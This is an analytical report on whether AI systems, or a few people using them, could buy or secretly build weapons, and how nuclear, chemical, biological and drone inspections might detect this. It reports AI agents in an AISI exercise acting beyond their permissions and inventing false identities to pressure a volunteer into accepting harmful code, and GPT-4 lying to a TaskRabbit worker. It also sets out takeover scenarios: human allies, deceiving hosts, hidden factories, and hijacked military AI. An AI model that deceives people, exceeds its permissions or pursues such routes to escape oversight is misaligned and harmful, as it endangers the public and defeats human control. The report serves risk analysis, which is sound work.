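AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. The models had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the machines and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

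In the most serious case, an agent created several false identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. Another agent left messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it left behind. AISI has found no resulting harm and plans an outside review by METR. AISI declined to be interviewed by Scientific American, so outsiders still depend largely on AISI's own reporting.

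Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to solve the exercise, and in some runs faulty instructions led them to believe they could not solve it within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI cannot yet tell when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

The false identities are the part most relevant to buying weapons. The tests show that an agent can invent people online and use them to seek a stranger's cooperation without being told to. But opening an account on a website for programmers is much easier than passing a bank's checks, and the agents did not buy any weapons or parts. The incident is better evidence that an AI system might try to deceive a seller than that it would succeed.

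### Can an AI system hire people?

An AI system can pay people to do physical tasks it cannot do itself, such as collecting a parcel. Researchers tried a simple version of this with GPT-4 in 2023, before OpenAI released the model. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker helped. A researcher had to operate the website for GPT-4, but a current AI agent could do that itself.

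Some services now let AI agents hire people. RentAHuman, which opened in early 2026, offers people who will run errands or attend meetings for a fee. Such errands are lawful, and a person hired to deliver a package may have no reason to ask what it contains.

In a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky supposes that many AI systems unite against humanity. The systems could win human allies by deception, threats or promises of better treatment later. They could also give these allies valuable inventions and advice on making money. The allies would then rent servers and buy property in their own names for an "AI headquarters". Because it would officially belong to humans, the authorities might find it very hard to notice the danger. From outside, it could look like a group of people renting computers for a financial business.

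Money would not be the main limit in this scenario. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. This estimate depends on a 2020s forecast of how much computing power such a system would need. Copies with the skills of well-paid programmers or traders could earn enough to pay a great many people.

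### What human allies can and cannot buy

Karnofsky's argument is strong for ordinary property. A landlord wants a tenant who can pay the rent, and a parts supplier wants a customer with a valid card. A human ally can be both, and would pass most of the checks described above because they are a real person.

To buy licensed arms, an AI system would need an ally that a government is willing to approve, such as an established arms company or a foreign defence ministry. There are few such buyers, and they have a lot to lose. Officials would also ask what the weapons were for, and might visit after delivery. It would probably be easier for an AI system to influence someone who already buys arms for a government than to set up a new buyer, but colleagues, auditors and legislators would still be watching that person.

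An ally who holds property for an AI system also has power over it. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot go to court if the ally keeps the money or sells the servers. It would have to rely on threats, loyalty, or paying a little at a time. Criminals have the same difficulty with their partners and often manage anyway, though many end up informing on each other.

Russia's recent sabotage campaign in Europe is a useful comparison, because the organisers recruit strangers online and may never meet them. In 2024 Dylan Earl, a young British man in contact with Russia's Wagner group on the messaging app Telegram, arranged an arson attack on a London warehouse that was sending supplies to Ukraine. Police caught him and the men he had recruited, and in 2025 a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. An online contact can therefore get people to commit serious crimes for money. The recruits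 are often careless, but police may not arrest them until after the attack.

Unwitting helpers are safer for the organiser because they have nothing to report. The Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for the Khan network may not have known what they were for. But somebody in the network had to know, and that person could inform on the others. An AI system might do that person's job itself, which would remove the most likely informer. It would still need every job it gave to outsiders to look harmless, which is much easier with motors and batteries than with explosives.

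### What a seller can check

A seller can sometimes recognise a dangerous order even when the buyer is a real person with a valid account. In DNA synthesis, for example, customers send a company a genetic sequence as text, and the company makes the DNA and posts it to them. Most customers use it for medicine or research, but some sequences come from dangerous viruses or code for toxins.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, compare the DNA sequences customers order with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customers are. If an order raises concern, a specialist asks why the customer wants it, and the company can refuse to fill it or alert the authorities. Screening began as a voluntary practice. In 2024 the American government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025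 Trump ordered officials to revise the rules.

This kind of check applies whether the customer is a human, an AI agent or a human working for one. An agent would have to explain the purpose of a suspicious order, and probably name an institution that the supplier could contact. Someone there would then have to confirm the story, and could object.

Sellers of drone parts cannot easily copy the method, because a motor for a weapon looks the same as one for a film crew's drone. They could look for other signs, such as a new customer ordering hundreds of motors for no clear reason, but many honest businesses also start that way. Explosives are easier to control because they have fewer lawful buyers and many countries already require a permit. An AI system with plenty of money and willing helpers would therefore probably have more trouble arming a drone than buying one.

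## Could an AI system, or a few people using one, build weapons in secret?

An AI system that could not buy a missile might try to build one. Building would require the consent of fewer sellers and officials, but it would take a site, machines, materials and a lot of physical work. Nobody has reported an AI system building weapons for itself, and today's robots cannot run a weapons factory without people. More capable AI could change this, according to Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes, which is about AI systems acting for themselves, and Forethought's 2025 study of coups, which is about a few people who control such systems.

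### From a safe site to a factory

Karnofsky starts from AI systems with human-level research and planning skills that have already united against humanity. He then argues:

1. There would be a huge number of these systems, because the computers that trained the first one could run many copies, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.
2. People could still switch off the servers if they saw the danger, so the systems would need a site under their own control.
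3. They could get one through human allies, by deceiving the company whose servers they run on, or by making a deal with a government.
4. From this site they could earn money, buy more property and computing power, and build factories.
5. The factories could make robots and weapons until the systems were strong enough to defeat everyone else, perhaps with help from AI systems elsewhere.

Karnofsky gets his figure of several hundred million copies by assuming that training the system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year. Both numbers come from his reading of a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He chose assumptions that fit a system arriving early, in about 2036, and says that Cotra's central assumptions would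 give even more copies.

The site would not have to stay secret the whole time. Karnofsky suggests that people might see the AI systems seeking independence and gathering resources without realising how large the threat was. By the time they did, the site might have enough weapons to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. He expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars can also break out quickly despite warning signs.

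### A private army without soldiers

Forethought starts from the observation that a large force now takes many people a long time to build, so others notice and stop it. Its argument has four further steps:

1. AI systems better than human experts at weapons research could do more in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.
2. With capable robots, AI could do the factory work as well, so few people or none would have to know.
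3. If only a few people had access to the best systems, nobody else would have comparable AI with which to keep them in check.
4. The force would not have to match the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times as many hours as a person. This assumes that such a system exists by then and needs no more computing power than a human brain. For physical work, Forethought cites a rough estimate from *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run. Mass production could bring this below $1.

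In Forethought's main example, a company does most of its building openly. It automates its own research, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which disable key officials and patrol the capital. The company makes no weapons before that order, so a weapons inspector would have found none. The plan is easier to carry out than a wholly secret one because the company can raise money, hire builders and connect to the power grid like any other business.

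### Which route needs the least new industry?

Building weapons is one of four ways Forethought thinks someone could use military AI to stage a coup. The other three involve taking over weapons the armed forces already have.

| Route | How the plotters get a force | Must the army already use autonomous weapons widely? | New industry needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command | The army's AI obeys one leader, even when the order is unlawful | Yes | None |
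| Secret loyalties | The army's AI secretly obeys someone outside the chain of command | Yes | None, but someone must corrupt the AI during development |
| Hacking | The plotters break into the army's AI systems and robots | Yes | None, apart from computers for the attack |
| Secret building | The plotters make their own weapons | No | Factories, machines, materials and power |

Exploiting flawed command would take the least work, since a head of state would only have to give the order, but it would work only for someone the weapons already obey. A company executive, or an AI system acting for itself, would have to plant a secret loyalty or hack the weapons. Forethought thinks hacking would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the army's systems, because those systems might share the same flaws.

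Building weapons in secret is the only one of the four that works against an army that still depends on human soldiers. But robots good enough to run a weapons factory would also be useful to armies, which would probably buy them, so by the time a secret factory became practical, there might be plenty of military robots to hijack. Building would then make sense mainly for someone far ahead of the army in technology, or with no way into its systems.

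### How many people can keep a secret?

A small calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that each of *n* insiders has the same chance *p* of exposing the project in any year. One insider keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − *p*. If insiders act independently, the probability that all of them keep it for *t* years is

(1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If each insider has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing a secret project, a project with 1,000 insiders has about a 0.7% chance of staying secret for five years. With 10 insiders, the chance is about 95%. The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, and these results depend heavily on it.

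*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses three secrets that came out to estimate the rate at which secrets leak. The three were the US National Security Agency's collection of internet data, which Edward Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the rate from the number of people involved and the years the secret lasted. His estimates ranged from about 1 in 245,000 to about 1 in 4,000 per person per year.

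| Yearly chance that one insider exposes the project | Secrecy after 5 years, 10 insiders | 100 insiders | 1,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 4,000 (Grimes's highest) | 99% | 88% | 29% |
| 1 in 245,000 (Grimes's lowest) | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% |

At a leak rate of 1 in 1,000, replacing most of the insiders with machines makes a project much more likely to stay secret, as Forethought expects. At Grimes's lowest rate, it makes almost no difference, because even 1,000 people would probably keep quiet. The Soviet Union's germ weapons programme, which had tens of thousands of staff, suggests that the rate can be very low in a police state.

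Grimes's estimates could be wrong in either direction. He counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as insiders, although far fewer probably knew of the programme, which makes his lowest rate too low. But he studied only secrets that came out, which may make his rates too high. His equation also differs slightly from the one above because it caps expected leaks at one a year. This gives large groups a higher chance of keeping a secret, 34% instead of 29% for 1,000 insiders at his highest rate. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) revised the equations for groups that grow or shrink, but this does not affect groups of constant size.

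In the formula, insiders are the people who understand the project, so unwitting helpers do not count. AI could keep the number of insiders low by planning each job so that no worker sees much of the project.

How long a secret must be kept matters as much as how many people know it. If a company builds its factories openly and turns to weapons only at the end, it may have to keep the secret for weeks instead of years. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a thousand insiders would have about a 90% chance of keeping it for five weeks. The company executive in Forethought's example therefore benefits from the robots' speed as well as from having fewer human employees.

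### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats every insider's decision as separate. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that the chance of a leak does not depend on what happened before. But real insiders influence each other. One defector may encourage others to leak, or a purge may frighten them into silence.

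The effect can be large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all 1,000 insiders are completely loyal, and a 50% chance that each has a 0.2% chance a year of exposing the project. The average risk per insider is still 0.1% a year, but the probability that the project stays secret for five years rises from 0.7% to about 50%. A leader who can choose people with the same strong loyalty is therefore much more likely to keep the project secret than the simple formula implies.

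Copies of an AI model are likely to make similar decisions. If the model is willing to help with an illegal weapon, a million more copies may add little risk that one will report the project. If the model would refuse or report it, the plotters may have no workforce. The copies can also leave written evidence, as OpenAI's agents did when they exchanged tens of thousands of messages before and during the attack on Hugging Face.

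The formula also covers only leaks by insiders. A project with no human insiders would still use electricity, order materials and have lorries coming and going. Outsiders, including neighbours, suppliers and customs officers, exposed parts of several earlier programmes. The formula therefore gives the chance that no insider talks, which is higher than the chance that nobody finds out.

### Robots are getting cheaper

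Todd based his estimate on humanoid robots that cost about $100,000 each, with perhaps 10,000 made a year. He assumed that every doubling of production would cut the cost by 20%, as happened with solar energy. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much production, would then cut the cost by nearly 90%.

Some robots already cost much less than Todd assumed. ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells its cheapest two-armed humanoid from $3,968. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% between 2023 and the first three quarters of 2025, to 167,000 yuan (about $25,000). But the average cost of making one fell by only 15%, to about $9,200, so cheaper manufacturing explains little of the fall in price.

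If a $25,000 robot lasted for 10,000 working hours, the machine itself would cost $2.50 an hour. The owner would also pay for repairs, electricity and the computing that controls it, which Todd put at about $10 an hour using OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. The investment bank William Blair forecasts that total operating costs could fall below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. That would be a large drop from $18, but still much more than $1.

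Production has grown too, although the counts disagree. The head of a Chinese industry body put the country's humanoid shipments from January to June 2026 at over 40,000, or 97% of the world total (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Another report gives a total of just over 22,000 for the same period (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*). Even this lower count, which covers only six months, is more than twice Todd's annual figure. Around the middle of the year, the bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of Chinese shipments for the whole of 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

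### Robots cannot yet replace a factory's workers

A low hourly cost matters little if the robot cannot do the job. In one of the best-known trials, robots made by the American company Figure loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026) says the trial took 11 months and 1,250 robot hours. One full-time employee works more hours than that in 11 months. Loading parts is also a much narrower job than setting up machines, finding faults and repairing them.

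Many factory customers want machines that work 99.99% of the time, because a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, the American robot maker Agility has reached this reliability in some specific tasks but not in general-purpose work. A secret factory could tolerate more stoppages than a car plant, but if nobody could go in to repair the robots, the robots would have to repair each other.

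Factories can also be automated without humanoids. For years, the Japanese company Fanuc has run production lines where robots build other robots unsupervised for weeks at a time. People still design and install the lines and deal with faults the machines can't handle. An AI system that could do those jobs through robots would replace them, but no public demonstration comes close to this in a whole factory.

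Optimists and sceptics disagree most about how long it would take to make enough robots once a capable one exists. Todd thinks manufacturers could convert car factories and reach a scale of a billion robots within five years, though he says it could take much longer. A reader replied that the bottleneck is usually getting materials to factories and rarely the factories themselves. A sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion practical robots. He compares robots with Waymo's driverless taxis, which already work but are taking years to spread because factories and official approvals take time.

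The sceptic's comparison fits machines that have to operate in public. A secret weapons factory would not wait for safety approval or need anything like a billion robots. But it would still face delays in getting machinery and materials, and secrecy would probably make those delays longer.

### Parts and power

Joints and their motors account for more than half the cost of building a humanoid robot, according to William Blair. The motors need strong neodymium magnets, and China makes most of the world's supply. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for some of these magnets. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said this was delaying the company's robot and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used for military purposes. Even Tesla, one of the world's largest carmakers, could not avoid that check, so a secret manufacturer outside China might struggle to get enough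 magnets for a large robot factory.

A maker inside China, or one that needed few robots, could build in secret more easily. A Chinese researcher quoted by ECNS says more than half of a humanoid robot's core components can come from the suppliers of electric-car makers. Orders for such parts would not look suspicious. Unitree says it makes more than 90% of its core components itself, so outside suppliers would see even less of the work of a similar company.

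Computing power also limits what a hidden site could do. Karnofsky estimates that each copy of a human-level AI would need 10^14 calculations a second. At that rate, one Nvidia H100 chip at full capacity could run about 20 copies. A thousand copies would need about 50 chips, which would fit in a small server room. But 300 million copies would need 15 million chips, which would draw more than 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, not counting cooling.

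Newer chips do more work per watt, and nobody knows how much computing power a human-level system would need. Still, a hidden site could hold a large design team much more easily than hundreds of millions of copies. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of copies could run underground, which seems unlikely with chips similar to today's. He is more persuasive when he imagines most copies running openly in company data centres and pretending to do their jobs.

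### Would millions of AI workers speed up a factory?

Some critics of Karnofsky's scenario doubt that so many AI workers could be useful so quickly. A new weapon has to go through prototypes and tests, and each round takes time, however fast the designers think. Managers would also have to divide the work sensibly among millions of AI workers. The critics also suspect the first developer might have only a year or two before rivals caught up.

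AI could shorten weapons development by simulating designs and testing many at once, and copies of one system might coordinate better than people do. Simulation works better for software and aerodynamics than for problems such as a bad weld or damp fuel. Iraq and Libya had drawings but still could not get their machines to work well, and an AI system without hands-on experience might have similar trouble.

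The same critics suggest that an AI system might not need to hide its site. If the United States and China saw human-level AI as a matter of survival, each might build fortified research centres with their own guards and power supply. The work would be classified, but the authorities would know about it. If the systems inside had hostile aims, they would already have a protected site, scientists and perhaps weapons projects. This seems more likely than an AI system secretly assembling the same things through hired helpers.

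### RAND asked a harder question

In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They did not consider whether AI would want to. They concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about, but not impossible. The project's leader, Michael Vermeer, summarises the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

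Vermeer writes that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to do four things: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough to succeed, and keep operating without human support. RAND concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four was missing.

In one of RAND's scenarios, an AI system would have to produce a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide while evading international monitoring. It is hard to see how anyone could hide production on that scale. Smugglers failed to hide a Houthi-bound cargo of about 750 tons, which Yemeni forces seized in June 2025, and the gases would weigh hundreds of thousands of times as much.

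RAND's critics reply that an attacker can take control of a country without killing everyone in it. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. The critics also object that RAND considered only three methods, and that an AI system could hire people to do some of the work that RAND thought would require capable robots.

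The critics are right that extinction is the wrong test for a coup or a takeover. But the Dutch surrendered to a large army that had already invaded, and the threat of further bombing was credible because Germany had the aircraft to carry it out, so their surrender does not show that conquest needs little equipment. An AI system or a small group would also need a force that people believed could carry out its threats.

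RAND's last requirement, operating without human support, is also a problem for Karnofsky's scenario. Someone has to maintain the power stations, mines and chip factories that AI systems depend on. Until robots can do that, a hostile system would have to keep many people alive and cooperative, and those people could strike or sabotage the work.

### Small forces and large ones

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct human workers before it can run fully autonomous robot factories. Directing people only requires better thinking and planning, while an autonomous factory also needs better robots. Until then, a secret army would need a large human workforce. The workers might not know what they were making, but some would probably guess, especially if they handled explosives or tested the weapons.

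A small number of drones would be easier to build in secret. The Islamic State assembled its drones in workshops without capable robots or modern AI, and a few people today can do the same work by hand. Current AI models can help with ordinary engineering and software, though developers train them to refuse requests to make weapons. A group would still need explosives, practical skill and somewhere to test the drones. Ten insiders would have a good chance of keeping the secret at any of Grimes's leak rates.

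Such a group could kill people or damage an airfield, but it could not hold a capital city. It would need enough weapons to defeat or deter the army, and the people or machines to keep them working for weeks. A few people, or an AI system, would need robots that do not exist yet to build a force of that size in secret, and they would have to hide a much larger flow of materials and power. Anyone with AI good enough to attempt this would probably do better to take over an army's weapons, or to build an ordinary robotics company and wait.

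## How could hidden production be detected when AI does much of the work?

A weapons factory run largely by AI would have few employees who could report it, but it would still leave physical traces. International inspectors have long looked for such traces of nuclear and chemical weapons work. They have much less to look for when the weapon is a germ, a small drone or a computer program.

### Counting nuclear material

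States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the declarations. At a plant that handles uranium, they compare the amount the records predict with the amount they measure. They call the gap *material unaccounted for* (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 517, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is three kilograms. Small gaps are normal because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes, so inspectors work out whether these causes could explain the gap. The International Atomic Energy Agency worries most about losing track of a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount that might be enough to make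 a nuclear bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion.

Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved material between inspectors' visits. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

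None of this finds a plant that a government never declared, and Iraq hid its programme this way in the 1980s. In 1997 the IAEA therefore introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. States that accept it also declare related work that involves no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples. According to IAEA figures, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had no protocol in force in June 2025.

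Even with the protocol, the agency often cannot confirm that a country has nothing undeclared. In its safeguards statement for 2025, it concluded that "all nuclear material" remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 138 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol. For the other 63, it drew this conclusion only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had any undeclared material or activities.

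Dust samples can expose work that ended long ago. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors found uranium particles at Turquzabad and Varamin in Iran. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) linked both sites and a third, Lavisan-Shian, to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also found that Iran had never credibly explained the evidence.

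Inspectors cannot fully account for nuclear material when they lose access to it. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the United States and Israel attacked. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In June, Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that Iran had not told the agency how much had survived or where it was. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, wanted inspectors to start by checking whether their old seals were intact.

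AI could do many of the calculations for a nuclear bomb programme, but the programme would still need uranium or plutonium and a plant to process it. Automation is therefore less of a problem for nuclear inspectors than for those who look for other weapons.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. They must declare any chemical weapons and the factories that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts. The listed chemicals range from nerve agents with almost no peaceful use to ingredients that industry uses in bulk. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors to some of the declared sites to check whether a plant's equipment, stocks and records match its declaration.

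The convention allows *challenge inspections* of undeclared sites. A member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another member's territory, and the accused government cannot refuse, although it may cover sensitive equipment. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention appears to have requested a challenge inspection of another member since the convention took effect in 1997. A government that requested one might have to reveal how it learned of the site, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused government could claim that the inspection had cleared it.

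Declarations can be incomplete, as Syria's was. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped destroy, but inspectors spent years asking about gaps in the declaration. The new authorities began to cooperate after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction in August 2026 of 42 munitions left over from Assad's programme.

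Britain wants members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to update its inspection system by their 2028 review conference. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* describes AI as both an opportunity for verification and a possible change to the threat. Software might detect odd patterns in chemical trade data, for example, but inspectors would still have to visit a plant to find out what it makes.

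### Five days left for the biological talks

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members are supposed to exchange annual reports on laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many don't submit one, and nobody checks the reports that are submitted. Inspection would be difficult because someone can grow a large quantity of germs from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that many companies as well as governments have the technology, and that the skills have spread around the world.

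Members tried to negotiate an inspection protocol in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), American drug companies lobbied against the protocol because they feared losing trade secrets.

In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification on its agenda again. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) says that nearly all delegations broadly support the direction of the draft, but Iran and Russia have raised objections. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text. They have one session left, on 7–11 December 2026, before the group reports to a review conference in 2027.

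Inspections are further off than that percentage suggests. On verification, the draft would mainly set up another working group. In February, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), members disagreed over whether all verification measures must be legally binding, and the issue came up again in August. Members can also go back on any paragraph if they do not agree on the whole report. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a separate dispute between states that want easier access to biological technology and states that insist on their right to refuse exports.

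Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). The working group's chair opened the session by citing reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. The convention will still have no inspectors even if members agree on everything in December.

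### What inspectors can look for

Inspection works best when a weapon needs a scarce material or a distinctive plant, and when inspectors can compare what they find with a declaration.

| Weapon | Scarce material | Distinctive plant | Declaration to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Yes |
| Chemical | Some ingredients | Sometimes | Yes |
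| Biological | Rarely | Rarely | Only the unchecked annual reports |
| Small drones | Explosives, to some extent | No | No |
| Software for autonomous weapons | No | No | No |

### A thousand strike drones

A thousand small strike drones would be a serious weapon for an armed group but take very little industry to make. Ukraine says it made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, or roughly 1,000 every four hours. An acquirer building 1,000 quadcopters would need 4,000 motors and 1,000 each of batteries, cameras and flight computers. The finished drones would weigh a few tonnes and could fit in one lorry.

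| Route | Records | Physical signs | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed purchase | Licence application, end-user certificate, contract, payments, shipping papers | Deliveries, storage, crew training | Licensing officials, customs, banks, embassy staff, sometimes legislators |
| Open purchase of civilian models | Shop orders, payments, drone registrations | Bulk deliveries, conversion work, test flights, explosives | Sellers, manufacturers, banks, aviation authorities, police |
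| Secret assembly from bought parts | Separate orders for motors, batteries and electronics; customs entries | Parcels, a workshop, test flights, explosives | Parts suppliers, customs, banks, police, neighbours |
| Making most parts | Orders for machine tools, magnets, wire and circuit boards; building permits; power bills | A larger site, waste, lorries, test flights, explosives | Equipment suppliers, customs, power companies, safety inspectors, police, intelligence services |

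Licensed purchases are the easiest to detect. In June 2024, for example, the Pentagon publicly notified Congress of a possible sale of 720 Switchblade strike drones to Taiwan for about $60 million.

When someone orders civilian drones, the seller is the first to see the order. In the United States, owners must register most drones heavier than 250 grams, and the drones must broadcast an identification signal in flight. These rules can help police trace a drone, but only once someone flies it.

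Evidence of secret assembly is more scattered. The battery supplier, the customs office and the bank may each see an ordinary transaction, and none of them normally has the others' records. Investigators who already suspect somebody can combine the records, but finding an unknown workshop this way is much harder.

An acquirer who makes most of the parts orders fewer drone components but needs more machines, electricity, space and skill, and is probably easier to find than one who buys ready-made motors. Every route except a licensed purchase also requires a separate source of explosives, which police can watch more easily than drone parts.

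If AI ran the workshop, the robots' logs and the records of the company hosting the AI model could provide evidence. A court could order the company to hand over its records. If the acquirer ran the model on its own machines, however, investigators would have to find those machines first.

Nearly all the authorities in the table belong to the country where the purchase or work takes place. If that country's government is building the drones itself, foreign inspectors have no general right to visit, so other states must depend largely on satellites, trade data and intelligence.

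### When only the software differs

One of these drones might have a camera, a radio and a small processor. Depending on its software, either a pilot steers it by radio and picks the target, or the drone searches the camera image for vehicles and attacks one by itself. A piloted drone may also need a capable processor to stay steady or keep following a target the pilot has chosen, so an inspector could take both versions apart and find identical parts.

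Inspectors enforcing the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They did this by measuring neutrons, because the warheads differed. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements of this kind, which experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can study the inside of an AI model, but not yet well enough to be sure what it will do.

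A weapon's hardware can still give clues about whether it is autonomous. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* says a specialised AI chip suggests autonomy but does not prove it, since the chip may only help a person choose targets. An armed drone with no receiver or software for remote control is more suspicious, but it may simply fly to preset coordinates, as the Houthis' long-range drones generally do.

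An inspector could also check the software. Suppose a government declares an approved program and deposits its *digital fingerprint*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could then pick drones at random and compare fingerprints. If a fraction *f* of the drones carry a different program, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

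If 100 of the 1,000 drones had an undeclared program, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten did, the chance would be about 26%.

These figures assume that the equipment reads the fingerprint correctly and that the drone has no hidden memory. A matching fingerprint shows only that the drone carries the declared program. That program could still be harmful, and somebody could install another after the inspectors leave. Inspectors would need to study or test the program to judge what it does, but governments such as Türkiye's have already refused to accept any duty to share source code.

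In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who work on arms control, suggested instead checking how armies had used a weapon. Each weapon would keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered. The army would keep the record but send its digital fingerprint to an international body, so investigators of a disputed attack could later tell whether anyone had altered the record. This seems more promising than trying to certify a drone as permanently non-autonomous. However, it would do little to detect hidden production, because a drone in storage has no attacks to record and a secret maker would not install the recorder.

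### New things to monitor

Researchers and governments have proposed other ways to make AI and automated production more visible.

| Proposal | What it would reveal | Cost to privacy and trade | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location and inventory tracking | Roughly where powerful AI chips are | Manufacturers or governments learn about customers' equipment; some buyers may go elsewhere | Location software exists, but no worldwide register |
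| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a site has and, with closer checks, what kind of work they do | Risks to trade secrets and customer data; possible shutdowns | Cameras and gate checks are close to ready; checks on the work itself are less mature |
| Reports of suspicious orders | Unusual buyers, quantities or combinations of goods | Sellers collect and share data about honest customers | Routine for banks and ingredients for explosives, but not for drone parts |
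| Oversight of automated factories | What a factory makes and when production changes | Inspectors see designs and production data | Cameras, seals and machine logs exist, but no inspectorate has the task |
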